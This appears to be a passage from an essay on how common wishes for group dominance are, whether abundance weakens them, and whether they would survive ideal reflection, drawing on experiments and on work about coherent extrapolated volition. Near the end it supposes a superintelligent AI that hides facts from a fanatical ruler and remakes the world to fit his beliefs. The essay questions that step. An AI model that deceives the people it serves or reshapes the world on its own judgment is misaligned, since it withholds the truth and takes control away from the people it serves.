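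The choice may reflect a practical worry. A child who is behind everyone else may have trouble getting into a university or finding a good job, so a parent who simply wants their child to do well could choose the lower score. Respondents may also have found the IQ question odd, since test designers set the average IQ at 100 and a score means little without comparison. Yet people who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the lead, by about 4 percentage points for each point on a seven-point scale. Practical worries alone would not obviously explain that difference.

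Parenthood also seems to matter. Each additional child in the household was associated with an increase of nearly 5 percentage points in the likelihood of choosing the higher relative IQ. However, the average respondent was 52 and most had no children at home, so many were answering about a child they had raised long ago or never had. The choice was also hypothetical and held back no real children.

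### Wanting power for its own sake

Wanting to outrank others is different from wanting to command them. In *Who wants Power?*, the economists Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) measured one narrow part of the desire to command. They defined power as influence over what other people get, and recruited 1,800 people in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. They wanted to know whether participants would pay for power when they did not care which result it produced.

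In the first step of the experiment, each participant repeatedly chose between giving two strangers 2,000 points each and giving one of them 3,000 and the other a different amount. Gomez-Martinez and Herz varied that last amount over ten rounds until they found the point at which the participant liked both options equally. In the second step, they offered the participant a choice between those two options for two new strangers, but another person could make the choice instead, and the participant could pay to keep it. The participant's own earnings did not depend on which option was chosen, and nobody else could see who had decided, so a participant who paid was paying for influence itself.

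Gomez-Martinez and Herz found a clear point of indifference for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4 percent paid to keep the decision, 39.8 percent would pay nothing either way, and 18.8 percent paid to avoid it. Those who paid to keep it gave up an average of 8.2 percent of the money they had for this part of the experiment, while those who paid to avoid it gave up 4.7 percent. Men and women did not differ.

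Although the stakes were modest, people who paid more for influence also cared less about equality when dividing points, were more favourable towards rule by strong leaders or the army, and scored higher on the social dominance questionnaire that Sidanius and colleagues used. These associations remained after adjusting for income, personality and other characteristics.

Still, paying to divide money between two strangers is very different from wanting one people to rule another. The strangers did not have to obey, and both received something. Some participants may have paid only because they enjoyed making a decision or disliked leaving it to someone they did not know. The experiment also gave power to individuals, whereas a person who wants dominance in the sense meant here wants it for a group. Someone who enjoys being in charge at work might not care whether their nation rules its neighbours,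 and a timid person might badly want it to.

### How many people hold each wish

These studies measure different choices by different people, and the number who seem to want their group to be ahead of others depends heavily on how the researchers offer that option, so the studies support only rough estimates of how common this preference is.

| Wish | Rough share | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
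| Partial, without wanting others to do worse | Half or more, towards most groups | Over half of the football fans helped their own side and passed up a free chance to widen the gap |
| Positional, even at a cost to the group | About one in six | The students who made Vladimir's choice |
| Positional, when a lead is free | About a third, and a majority against a bitter rival | The fans who withheld help |
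| Spiteful | Probably under a quarter towards ordinary rivals | The fans who chose harm, many of whom may have had other motives |
| Dominance | Unknown | Two in five people paid for a little personal influence |
| Expansive | Unknown | None of these studies tested it |

The categories overlap, since the same fan might help both sides in one match and withhold help in another. The figures therefore describe how people act towards particular opponents more than they sort people into types. Some errors understate the wish for superiority and others overstate it. Shame probably leads some people to hide it, while tiny stakes let others indulge a wish they would drop if it cost them a month's pay. Most of the evidence also comes from students and from Western countries.

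The students in Los Angeles scored an average of only 2.27 out of 7 on the social dominance questionnaire, which may be the best clue to how common the desire for dominance is. Most of them said they disagreed with statements in favour of ranking groups. But students at a Californian university are an unusually poor sample for estimating how many people want their nation to rule others.

To study expansive wishes, researchers would need a different kind of experiment. They would have to keep offering people more land, wealth or descendants for their own group, and see whether those people ever decided that the group had enough.

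## Whether wealth and security weaken group rivalry

The people in the experiments described so far live in a world where groups still compete for jobs, land and safety. If that competition is why they want their group to be ahead, the desire may fade once everyone has plenty and no group can attack another. Some theories in psychology and international relations support this idea, because they treat rivalry as a response to scarcity or threat rather than something people want for its own sake.

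A nation might oppose a neighbour's growth for three reasons, which lead to the same tariffs and the same armies but need different remedies.

| Reason | What would remove it | What abundance does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the neighbour's gain is the nation's own loss | Evidence that both can gain | Supplies that evidence, at least for ordinary goods |
| Fear that the neighbour will dominate the nation | Reliable protection | Little, because the neighbour gets richer too |
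| Wish to dominate the neighbour | Ruling it, or no longer wanting to | Little |

### Sherif's summer camps

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif's realistic conflict theory holds that groups become hostile when they compete for something only one of them can have, and friendlier when they must cooperate to get something they both want. In 1954 Sherif and colleagues tested this on 22 boys, aged about eleven, at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. They split the boys into two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and kept them apart for about a week. Then they announced a tournament, with a trophy, medals and pocketknives for the winners and nothing for the losers. The boys were soon trading insults, burning flags and raiding each other's cabins.

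Shared meals and films did not reduce the hostility, which eased only after the staff arranged problems that neither group could easily solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that would not start. By the end, about a third of the friends the Rattlers named and a quarter of those the Eagles named were in the other group, up from fewer than one in ten.

Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018), a history of these studies, describes an earlier camp that Sherif abandoned in 1953. The boys there had made friends before the staff divided them into groups, and a tournament failed to turn them into enemies. The staff played tricks to make each group blame the other, but the boys came to suspect the staff instead. At Robbers Cave, however, the boys wanted to challenge the other group as soon as they learned of it, before the tournament began. Competition for a prize may therefore be neither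 enough to cause hostility nor necessary for rivalry.

The boys in the Robbers Cave experiment were not poor, either. They had plenty of food and fought over a tournament that only one group could win. Even if every boy had received one of the prize knives, there would still have been only one trophy. The hostility ended because the groups needed each other to solve shared problems, such as a failure of the camp's water supply. Abundance could make such mutual need rarer. If every nation had machines that could repair its own water supply, nations would have fewer problems to solve together.

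*Relative Deprivation and Relative Wealth Enhances Anti-Immigrant Sentiments* (Jetten, Mols and Postmes, 2015) reviews the wider evidence on hardship and hostility and finds it mixed. Many studies link economic downturns to harsher attitudes towards minorities. But a famous finding, that lynchings in the American South rose when cotton prices fell, did not hold when other researchers examined a longer period. A separate review found that, in most studies, competition for jobs did not shape attitudes to immigration.

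### When states care who gains more

Scholars of international relations have a similar dispute over relative gains. Realists hold that a state may turn down a deal that makes it richer if a rival would gain more from it. Liberal institutionalists hold that states care mainly about their own gains, which makes cooperation easier. Both camps usually treated this as a disagreement about what states want. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) uses a simple game-theoretic model to trace the concern with relative gains to the constraints states face.

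The argument assumes that states care only about what they themselves end up with. Suppose a deal would enrich two states, but one more than the other. If the state that gains more can turn its lead into military strength, and its losses from fighting would be small enough, it may later use that strength to take what the other has. The other state foresees this and refuses the deal. If the losses from fighting would outweigh the gains, the same state accepts, because the lead no longer threatens it. Its concern with relative gains can therefore change with the expected losses from war, even though its preferences stay the same.

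In a hypothetical case, two nations, North and South, each have 100 units of wealth. A trade deal would raise North to 110 and South to 130. After that, either can attack, and the winner takes everything. Each nation's chance of winning is its own wealth squared, divided by the sum of both nations' squared wealth, so the richer nation's lead in its chance of winning is proportionally larger than its lead in wealth.

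| | No deal | Deal, then peace | Deal, then South attacks; war costs each side 5 | Deal, then South attacks; war costs each side 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North expects | 100 | 110 | 95 | 80 |
| South expects | 100 | 130 | 135 | 120 |

After the deal, South would win a war 58 percent of the time, so by attacking it could expect about 140 of the 240 units, minus its losses from fighting. If those losses are 5 units, South does better by attacking, so North should refuse the deal. If they are 20 units, South would be worse off attacking, and North can safely accept.

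When war is cheap, North gives up a gain of 10 to stop South from gaining 30. Someone who estimated North's comparison coefficient, r, from this choice would conclude that it is above one third, even though it is zero.

The outcome depends on how much war costs compared with what the winner can take, so greater wealth alone does not solve North's problem. If every number in the table were a thousand times larger, including the cost of war, South would face the same choice. Abundance could make the problem worse if it made weapons cheap along with everything else. Better defences would help even if nobody got richer.

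Uneven growth is another danger. Powell (1996) argued that war becomes more likely as the gap widens between how much each state has and how much power it has. When the two match, a war would leave the division roughly as it is, so it isn't worth fighting. A nation that suddenly became much stronger while its borders stayed the same would have more to gain from force, even if all its neighbours were getting richer.

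*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post for politics students, agrees with Powell that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. It adds that when states divide something worth fighting over, a larger share for one always means a smaller share for the other. For example, China and India agreed in 1993 to respect a border that China had largely imposed after the 1962 war. Any goodwill that followed was welcome but did not give India the land it wanted.

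Powell's argument explains how states with no wish to outdo each other can behave as if they wanted to, but it does not show that real states lack this wish. A government that wanted status for its own sake, as Wohlforth thinks great powers often do, might refuse North's deal even if war were impossible.

### Fear and malice in the laboratory

Experimenters can separate fear from malice by changing who is able to attack. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review games in which people can destroy a stranger's money without gaining any themselves. In one, by Abbink and de Haan, two players built up earnings over several rounds, and a player could pay to "deactivate" the other, which destroyed the other's earnings and made retaliation impossible. The rate of destruction was 77.8 percent when both players had this power and zero when only one did.

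Simunovic and colleagues found much the same in a simpler game. About half the players attacked when both players could, but only 4 percent did when the other player could not attack. When the experimenters also offered a way to block an attack, most of those who had attacked before chose the defence instead. These results fit Powell's argument well, since the experimenters varied how secure the players were.

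Some people harm others even when they have nothing to fear. Jeon and Mago describe two other experiments in which players could destroy a powerless stranger's money. In the first, 15.5 percent did so, and in the second, about 11 percent. The second, by Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), had more than 400 American participants, and telling them which party the stranger supported made both Democrats and Republicans more destructive, especially Democrats. Fear of retaliation cannot explain this, although moral disapproval might. In Simunovic's game, which used arbitrary groups, group membership made no significant difference.

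People also seem to behave worse when they decide together. In experiments by Bauer and colleagues (2024), with more than 10,000 participants, the rate of destruction rose from roughly 4 percent to 13 percent when people acted in a group, mainly because nobody felt personally responsible. Nations always act through groups, so individual choices may make nations look more peaceful than they are. However, none of these games let anyone rule another player, so they measure malice and fear more than a wish for dominance.

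### Herders with good and bad pasture

Scarcity may make people more willing to do harm even when they feel safe. *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2014) compared herders in two areas of southern Namibia with similar population densities. Because their soils differ, one area produced less than 100 kilograms of plant matter per hectare and the other between 400 and 800. All 120 participants were Nama. Each received 10 Namibian dollars and could pay 1 to destroy 5 of an anonymous partner's, and the partner had the same choice. An earlier version, *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013), gives the full design.

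In the area with poor grazing, 40 percent of people destroyed their partner's money, compared with 23.3 percent in the area with better grazing. Prediger and colleagues also asked people whether they expected their partner to do the same.

| | Poor grazing | Better grazing |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed money, among those who expected an attack | 93% | 69% |
| Destroyed money, among those who did not | 22% | 7% |

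These percentages imply that about 15 people in the poor area and 16 in the better one expected an attack, so scarcity does not seem to have made the herders more fearful. Ten more people destroyed money in the poor area than in the better one, and people who expected no attack accounted for about seven of those ten. But scarcity did not make the herders less cooperative. In a separate game where contributions to a common fund benefited everybody, people in the poor area gave 47 percent of their money and those in the better area gave about 45 percent.

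The partners were neighbours from the same people, so the study can't show that scarcity sets one people against another. A 2020 study of Syrian refugees by Saleh, also described by Jeon and Mago, comes closer to showing this. Refugees in camp districts with fewer facilities destroyed more, and refugees were more destructive towards people from other districts than towards people from their own.

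### Believing that others' gains are losses

A zero-sum belief is the belief that one party's gains come at another's expense, whether or not they do. *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* (Davidai and Tepper, 2023) reviews the research and identifies threat, scarcity and too little reflection as causes. These beliefs are more common when GDP is low or inflation is high, and experimenters can strengthen them by showing people gloomy economic forecasts.

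*Slicing the Social Pie* (Wei, 2022), a University of Chicago dissertation, tested whether abundance weakens zero-sum thinking, the belief that one person's gain is another's loss. In one experiment, 1,080 people read about an imaginary technology company, and some also read that it had plenty of money and opportunities for every employee. Those who did averaged 3.35 on a seven-point scale of agreement with zero-sum statements about the company, and the rest averaged 3.63. In another experiment, 1,091 people furnished an imaginary office. Those with $1,500 to spend, enough for the best of everything, averaged 3.41, while those with $400 averaged 4.00. Abundance even weakened the belief that respect for one employee means less for another.

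But competition had a larger effect than plenty. Wei also varied whether the company had a competitive or a collaborative culture, and the competitive culture raised scores by 0.95 points in the first experiment and 0.83 in the second. People who read about a competitive company with plenty for everyone averaged 3.82, compared with 3.03 for the collaborative company. A rich world in which nations still compete for first place might resemble the competitive company.

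Views of real institutions may also be harder to change than views of imaginary ones. Wei gave current and recent business students brochures that stressed either competition or collaboration at their own school, and found no effect on their zero-sum beliefs. The experiments on abundance also did not involve rival groups.

Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, studied the effects of much longer experience. They asked 20,400 US residents whether gains for some countries, ethnic groups, income classes or immigrants come at the expense of others. They also used the World Values Survey to compare people around the world. Those who had experienced faster economic growth in their first twenty years were slightly less inclined to zero-sum thinking. An extra 5 percentage points of growth a year went with a score about 0.02 lower on a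 scale from 0 to 1.

A country would have to grow by 41 percent a year to become a thousand times richer in twenty years. If the same straight line held that far beyond the data, which is a very large assumption, the average score would fall only from about 0.5 to 0.35. Abundance might lower it further, because it would change how people live in ways that ordinary growth does not.

In the American data, people whose families had risen economically also held weaker zero-sum beliefs. However, Chinoy and colleagues measured this rise by asking how each generation's income compared with that of other households at the time, and families can't all move up relative to one another even if they all become richer.

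Zero-sum beliefs are sometimes correct. Among Black Americans, Chinoy and colleagues found stronger zero-sum thinking in people whose ancestors were enslaved, and slavery did enrich some people by robbing others. People with this family history may have good reason to worry about who holds power, and cheaper goods would not address that worry.

One experiment in Davidai and Tepper's review shows how easily the three motives can be confused. Americans became less likely to see relations with China as zero-sum after researchers affirmed that the United States had an advantage over China. This may have calmed a fear of Chinese power or satisfied a wish to be ahead. Either way, it would be hard to reassure Chinese people the same way without alarming the Americans again.

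### Hostility in good times

Scarcity may not be the only cause of hostility toward outsiders. In *The Wealth Paradox*, Mols and Jetten (2017) argue that far-right parties can succeed without an economic crisis, and that the people who fear immigration most are not always the poorest. In the German city of Braunschweig in the early 1930s, the Nazis won about 36 percent of the vote overall but more than 60 percent in the seven upper-middle-class precincts, according to research that Jetten and colleagues cite. Those voters were comfortable, but they were living through a depression and had a lot to lose.

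Jetten and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2014 Swiss referendum on limiting immigration. Across the 26 cantons, support for limits was higher where incomes were higher and unemployment was lower. Many other differences between cantons could explain this, so the researchers also ran experiments. They randomly assigned people to a poor, middle or well-off income group in an imaginary country called Bimboola, let them choose a house, a car and a holiday, and then asked about newcomers. The table shows average opposition to newcomers on a seven-point scale.

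| Participants | Poor group | Middle group | Well-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 Australian students | 3.48 | 3.03 | 3.50 |
| 151 online workers | 4.39 | 3.93 | 4.45 |

The differences are about half a point and the samples are small, but the pattern was the same in both experiments. In the second experiment, people were also more hostile to newcomers if they had read that the gap between rich and poor was growing, even though their own group's income had not changed.

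In a survey of 621 Australians, Jetten and colleagues tested several explanations for why well-off people might oppose immigration and found support only for fear about future wealth. *Prosperous but Fearing to Fall*, by Jetten, Mols and Steffens, describes later studies that examined this "fear of falling" directly. The University of Queensland's *Wealthy turn anti-immigrant when their riches are threatened* (2020) reports that opposition to immigration was associated with a fear of losing wealth in all four of these later studies.

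Because the prosperous people felt threatened, the paradox is less of a problem for the view that threat causes rivalry. Abundance could remove their fear of becoming poor. But the well-off group in Bimboola was well off partly by comparison with the other groups, and people who fear losing that advantage would have just as much to fear in a country where everyone owned a mansion. Leaders can also keep such fears alive because, as Mols and Jetten point out, they influence how voters see their economic future.

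Despite the paradox, hardship can still worsen group rivalry. PsyPost's *Worsening economic conditions fuel anti-immigrant conspiracy beliefs and support for violence* describes six studies that linked hardship to conspiracy beliefs about immigrants. In one, participants who read a false story that immigrants were secretly damaging the economy became more hostile and more willing to support violence, especially if the researchers had assigned them to a poor group in a simulated society.

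Attitudes to immigration are a poor measure of the desire to dominate other groups, because someone who wants foreigners to stay away may have no interest in ruling them.

### The distance from real abundance

None of these studies covered conditions close to material abundance. A day's wage in the Namibian study area was about 40 Namibian dollars, worth roughly $6 in purchasing power, so even the herders with better pasture were poor by the standards of rich countries. Prosperous Swiss and Australians can still lose their jobs or savings, or see the value of their homes fall. A country that grows by 5 percent a year for twenty years becomes 2.7 times as rich, which is less than one and a half doublings, while a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings.

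Complete security is just as far from anything in these studies. Even the richest countries today have neighbours or rivals that could do them great harm, so their behaviour can't show what people would want if they were both rich and safe. The games with powerless opponents come closest. In these, fewer than one in six players attacked, and in at least one game none did. That is encouraging, but the players were mostly strangers with no shared history, and they could only destroy a little money.

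Zero-sum beliefs may also outlast the conditions that produced them. Chinoy and colleagues found that Americans' zero-sum beliefs still reflect where their grandparents grew up and whether their families had prospered. If abundance changes beliefs as slowly, the first people to live with it will still have many of the beliefs they learned under scarcity, and they may decide what advanced AI should do about group rivalry.

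## Whether wishes for group dominance would survive ideal reflection

An AI could act on what people would want after ideal reflection, once they knew the facts and had thought them through, rather than on beliefs they learned under scarcity. If nobody still wanted their own group to rule others after that reflection, the AI would not have to settle the hardest conflicts between groups.

There are three main arguments that people would give up the wish for group dominance on ideal reflection. The wish often rests on false beliefs, many people who have it wish they didn't, and it may lose its appeal once people see that their rivals want the same thing and have equal reason to want it.

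### Dominance wishes that rest on false beliefs

Some people want their nation to rule its neighbours because they think its people are wiser or that the neighbours are planning an attack. If they learned that neither was true, they would have no reason left to want it.

Beliefs about rivals do seem to be predictably too negative. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of research on American politics, reports that Democrats and Republicans each overestimate the other side's support for antidemocratic actions, its willingness to use violence, and how much it dislikes and dehumanizes them. People with more exaggerated beliefs tend to be more hostile themselves, which gives the other side better grounds for its fears.

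But some fears are justified, and a nation that learned of a real plan to conquer it would want power more than before. It would want that power for safety, so a reliable defence could satisfy it. Beliefs about superiority are harder to deal with. A people may be right that its engineers are better than its neighbours'. The wish to rule then depends on a further judgement, that the more capable should govern the less capable, and no discovery about engineers can disprove that judgement.

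The belief that a neighbouring group is unfit to govern itself may also be an excuse. People who want to rule that group have a motive to believe this, and if they lose one excuse they may find another. Ideal reflection would remove every false excuse and show whether the wish to rule remained, but no experiment can do that.

### An experiment with 25 ways to reduce hostility

The nearest large experiment concerns American political parties. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) tested short online exercises meant to make Democrats and Republicans less hostile to each other. Researchers and activists submitted 252 proposals, and the team tested 25 of them on 32,059 people.

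They measured dislike of the other party partly by asking people how warmly they felt towards it and partly by giving them 50 cents to share with one of its supporters. They also asked whether people supported undemocratic practices by their own party, such as refusing to accept an election defeat, and whether they supported violence against the other side. All the scales ran from 0 to 100.

| | Average with no treatment | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction, in points | Share of the effect left after two weeks |
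|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the other party | 68.1 | 23 of 25 | 10.5 | 32% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 of 25 | 5.8 | 7% |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 of 25 | 2.8 | 53% |

On average, the treatments reduced dislike by 5 points, about as much as it had grown over eight years. Voelkel and colleagues retested only some of the treatments two weeks later, in a follow-up survey of 8,644 people. Six of the ten retested for dislike still had a detectable effect, but only one of ten effects on support for undemocratic practices or violence lasted.

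Support for undemocratic practices is the closest of these measures to a dominance wish, because ignoring elections lets a party rule people who voted against it. In the treatment that reduced this support most, participants guessed how many of their rivals supported undemocratic actions, then learned that the true figure was quite low. It seems that some people are willing to break the rules because they expect the other side to break them first. This is the best evidence in the study for the argument from false beliefs, although little of the effect remained after two weeks.

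In another treatment, people were told that their own party was dominating American politics and would continue to. This increased their support for undemocratic practices and did not reduce their dislike of the other party, as it might have if that dislike came from fear.

None of this tests ideal reflection. The treatments took minutes, and their designers chose them to push people in one direction, whereas someone reflecting properly would also hear the best case for the other side. Many did not work by giving reasons, so any warmth they produced, even if it is good, was not a conclusion people reached by reasoning. The largest fall in dislike came from a video that *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes as a brewery's commercial. In it, pairs of strangers build a bar together, learn that they disagree about politics, and stay to talk over a beer.

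It is equally hard to say why the effects faded. People may have gone back to their old views because they thought about the exercise and rejected it, or because they went back to the same news and friends. The experiment shows that people have false beliefs about their rivals and that correcting these can help for a while, but it can't show how much of the wish for dominance would remain if all their beliefs were true.

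### Wishes that people regret

People sometimes wish they had different desires. A woman might feel pleasure at the news that the economy of her country's old enemy has collapsed, then feel ashamed of it. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), would take account of her shame because it is based on what people would want if they were more like the people they wished they were.

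People can have strong wishes that they disown. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an online essay, cites the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of making Hitler suffer. Sapolsky insists that he never wants to act on it.

Group dominance is one of the easier wishes to be proud of. Someone who wants to boss their colleagues around may suspect that this is a fault, but someone who wants their nation to lead the world may regard it as loyalty and wish they were more devoted to the cause. The essay on fanaticism makes the same point about religious fanatics, who may wish to be more devout and unwavering, not more humble or open-minded. Helping people who want their group to dominate become who they wish they were would then strengthen that desire.

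Regrets also need to survive reflection. A patriot might be embarrassed by their patriotism only because their friends laugh at it.

### Rivals with equal reason

Suppose a citizen of Arda, one of the invented nations described earlier, says that Arda ought to rule Bera because Ardans care deeply about their way of life. Berans care just as deeply about theirs. If caring this deeply is a reason for Arda to rule Bera, it is an equally good reason for Bera to rule Arda, so it can't show that either should.

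This is a strong objection to anyone who claims a right to rule. But people can want something without claiming a right to it. Two chess players each still want to win even though each knows that the other wants to win just as much and for the same reasons.

Taken further, the argument would also count against harmless loyalties. Parents still favour their own children even though they know other parents love theirs just as much. In the Forethought essay on how good the future could be, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of reflection, this person might find no rational justification for putting their partner's interests above anyone else's. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many people would buy a different present if they knew this.

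One can object to group dominance without objecting to all partiality. Everyone can give their own partner a birthday present, but nations can't all rule one another. A person who wanted only what they could justify to everybody would therefore drop the wish to dominate and keep their other partial wishes. This argument works for people who care about justifying themselves to outsiders, but fanatics often don't.

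One of the 25 treatments came close to this argument. Participants gave their views on divisive issues, then answered again as if they had been born into different circumstances. Dislike of the other party fell by only 1.8 points, one of the smaller effects in the study. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* reports more success with a related exercise, in which people read how one member of the other party formed their beliefs, and then read that every other member has such a story too. Both exercises encourage people to understand their rivals, but neither asks them to give up a wish to rule because their rivals have the same wish.

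### Wanting to rule for its own sake

A citizen might want his nation to rule its neighbours without having any false beliefs about them or about his own people. Better information would not change his mind, and because he is happy to want this, he has no regret that might lead him to give up the wish on reflection. He also claims no right to rule. If told that his neighbours have as much reason to want to rule, he would agree, as the chess player would, and still want his side to win.

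Of the three arguments, only the argument from equal reason has much chance of persuading him, and only if he also cares about fairness, as most people do to some degree. He would then have two conflicting wishes and would have to decide which mattered more to him. If he didn't care about fairness at all, none of the three arguments would give him a reason to change.

The Mongol conquests may be a historical case of seeking dominance for its own sake. A commenter on the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that the Mongols did not consider their enemies evil and simply wanted an empire. People like this could be easier to live with than fanatics, even if no amount of reflection changed them. Someone who wants to rule but hates no one and doesn't think God demands it has less reason to refuse a good bargain.

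### Whether wanting to be on top is a mistake

The wish for group dominance may itself be an error, but we can't tell from its evolutionary origin alone. People are often insensitive to scale, and may offer about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Evolution presumably left us with this habit, but most people who notice it in themselves think they should correct it. Evolution also left us with a desire for status, so it may seem arbitrary to correct one and respect the other. But love for one's children also evolved, and that doesn't make it a mistake.

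Some people who discuss CEV online have suggested that an AI should treat a wish for status as an error if one person could satisfy it only at another's expense, but respect it if the contest did some good, as when scientists compete to make discoveries. This rule is sensible for someone choosing goals for all humanity, because it removes wishes that can't all be met. But it gives no individual a reason to think they are wrong about what they want.

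Someone who would pay the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 usually also believes that each bird matters, so their offers conflict with their own belief. Wanting to rule conflicts with what other people want, but that doesn't make it inconsistent. Finding out whether it also conflicts with the person's own values seems to require working out everything they care about and how much, which is the whole task of ideal reflection.

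### Choices that reflection leaves open

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a more general reason to doubt that reflection would lead people to agree. If there are no moral facts, nothing is right or wrong independently of what people value, so reflection can only improve on what each person already cares about. People can do this in many ways, and nothing outside them determines which is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these open choices "free parameters", meaning settings that someone has to fix before a procedure gives an answer.

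Some of these settings concern how to reflect. People have to decide what to do when two of their values conflict, how much to trust their first reactions compared with a simple general principle, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far they are willing to depart from their initial views.

Mira, an invented citizen, feels strongly that her nation should rule its neighbours. She also feels, a little less strongly, that no people should rule another against its will. On reflection, she notices the conflict.

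| How Mira resolves the conflict | What she concludes | Does the dominance wish survive? |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps whichever conviction she feels more strongly | Her nation should rule | Yes |
| She keeps whichever is the more general principle | No people should rule another | No |
| She changes her views as little as possible | No people should rule another, except hers | Yes |
| She keeps whichever fits better with the rest of her views, including her anger at a past occupation of her own country | No people should rule another | No |

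Mira makes no factual mistake in any row. To call the way of reflecting in one row the right one, we would need a standard that doesn't depend on Mira's values, and it is hard to see where such a standard would come from if there are no moral facts.

People's agreement today is weak evidence that they would still agree after ideal reflection, because they have done very little reflecting so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people to walkers who set out from the same spot. If two walkers' directions differ by 5 degrees, they are less than a metre apart after 10 metres, but almost 9 miles apart after 100 miles.

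However, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree almost exactly on what the best future looks like. Agreeing to give up dominance is far less demanding. Two people could disagree forever about which experiences are most valuable and still both think that no nation should rule another. The argument from free parameters shows that nothing guarantees the end of dominance wishes, but it doesn't show that they would be common. Even uncommon wishes could cause trouble, since 80 million people would still have them if 99 percent of 8 billion people gave them up.

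If there are moral facts, agreement would be more likely but not guaranteed. Everyone might learn that it is wrong to rule others, and some might not care, just as people can believe they ought to give more to charity and still not give more. If believing that something is wrong always weakened the desire to do it, people who enjoyed ruling others would have a motive to avoid learning that it is wrong.

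Far fewer governments openly praise conquest than did so a century ago, but this change may not have come entirely from free reflection. Germany and Japan fought for empires in the Second World War and embraced democratic values after a crushing defeat. Moorhouse and MacAskill list them among the cases in which outside pressure changed what people believed. Their example of how this can happen is the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, no doubt sincerely, but this doesn't show what their ancestors would have concluded if left to think freely.

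### How far human values would agree

*An even deeper atheism*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, applies Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about AI to people. Yudkowsky argues that people can discover a belief is false when predictions based on it fail, but that nothing similar corrects a goal. An AI that reflected on its goals could therefore end up with any of a vast number of consistent ones, most of them terrible for us. Carlsmith asks why the same would not be true of humans, who also start with conflicting motives.

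People start much closer to one another than to an AI, since they have similar bodies, genes and upbringings. Carlsmith accepts this but points out that nobody has shown it to be enough to make their values converge on reflection. Moral views that agree about ordinary life can diverge sharply when someone takes them to extremes. Two patriots might support the same policies all their lives because both want their country safe and respected, but with unlimited power, one might create a world of equal nations and the other an empire.

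Much of what people want, including status, is for themselves, their families and their communities. Optimists can suppose that such wishes would fade on reflection, or matter less once people had plenty. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis and wants to see it defended. He thinks a great many people would shape the future far better than an AI with alien goals, and he isn't claiming that people are hopelessly opposed. But he thinks their agreement after reflection has to be shown, and that wanting it to be true is a reason to be careful.

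### Fanatics and people who enjoy cruelty

David Althaus, who writes about the worst long-term risks from human values, is most worried about fanatical ideologies and malevolent traits such as sadism. Some people with malevolent traits would get rid of them if they could, but others approve of them and see empathy as weakness. Althaus expects fanaticism to matter more in a rich world, because once nobody needs a job, politics will be less about creating jobs and more about what people value for its own sake.

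*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey that gives some idea of how many people might start reflecting from an extreme position. The survey covered 3,082 adults in six countries, and the results are for the 1,084 who passed checks on attention and honesty. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, and also answered in separate questions that extreme punishment should last "forever" and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 percent gave all three answers. People who wanted hell to exist were also somewhat more likely to insist that their group get the respect it was due (a correlation of about 0.30).

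The respondents were paid to take the survey, and they answered a strange question quickly. The survey was also about punishment, which they presumably thought was deserved, rather than about ruling other groups. The results don't show how many would give the same answer after a year's thought, let alone after ideal reflection.

The essay's main argument is that fanatics would reject the starting point of reflection. Someone who believes a holy book contains the whole truth does not think learning more should change their mind. In its example, a theocratic ruler in 2040 has had thousands of people tortured or killed, and he gains control of a superintelligent AI. Learning that his beliefs were false would destroy everything that gave his life meaning. An AI that cared about him might spare him that pain and change the world to fit his beliefs instead.

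This last step is questionable. Ideal reflection by definition includes learning the facts, so an AI that hid them from the ruler would not be helping him reflect ideally. But if reflection also means becoming the person he wishes he were, and he wishes to be a man whom no fact could shake, the two requirements conflict. Somebody has to decide which takes priority, and that choice is another free parameter.

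Yudkowsky was more hopeful in the original account of CEV. He suggested that building a safe superintelligence might require so much intellectual humility that a terrorist group able to do it would see why it should consult all of humanity, and that reflection would then wear away much of the group's fanaticism. The essay replies that the group could steal the technology, and that fanatical governments have built rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming humbler. It does offer some hope of persuading fanatics to accept a neutral way of learning, by arguing that if they are right, more knowledge can only prove it.

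Less extreme people might refuse too. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would think the idea of reflecting on what is good makes no sense, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealized selves alien and unappealing. Many might accept only advice that took their loyalties for granted, much as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook. A nationalist could ask an AI how to make the nation great and never ask whether the nation should rule anyone. The AI might be able to work out what the nationalist would want after ideal reflection, but if it acted on that, it would be acting on a wish the nationalist does not have and may never accept.

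## Leaving dominance wishes out of what an AI counts

If, even after ideal reflection, some people would still want their nation to rule others, an AI that adds up everyone's wishes has to decide how much weight to give that wish. One proposal is for the AI to exclude every wish to harm or dominate another group before adding up the rest.

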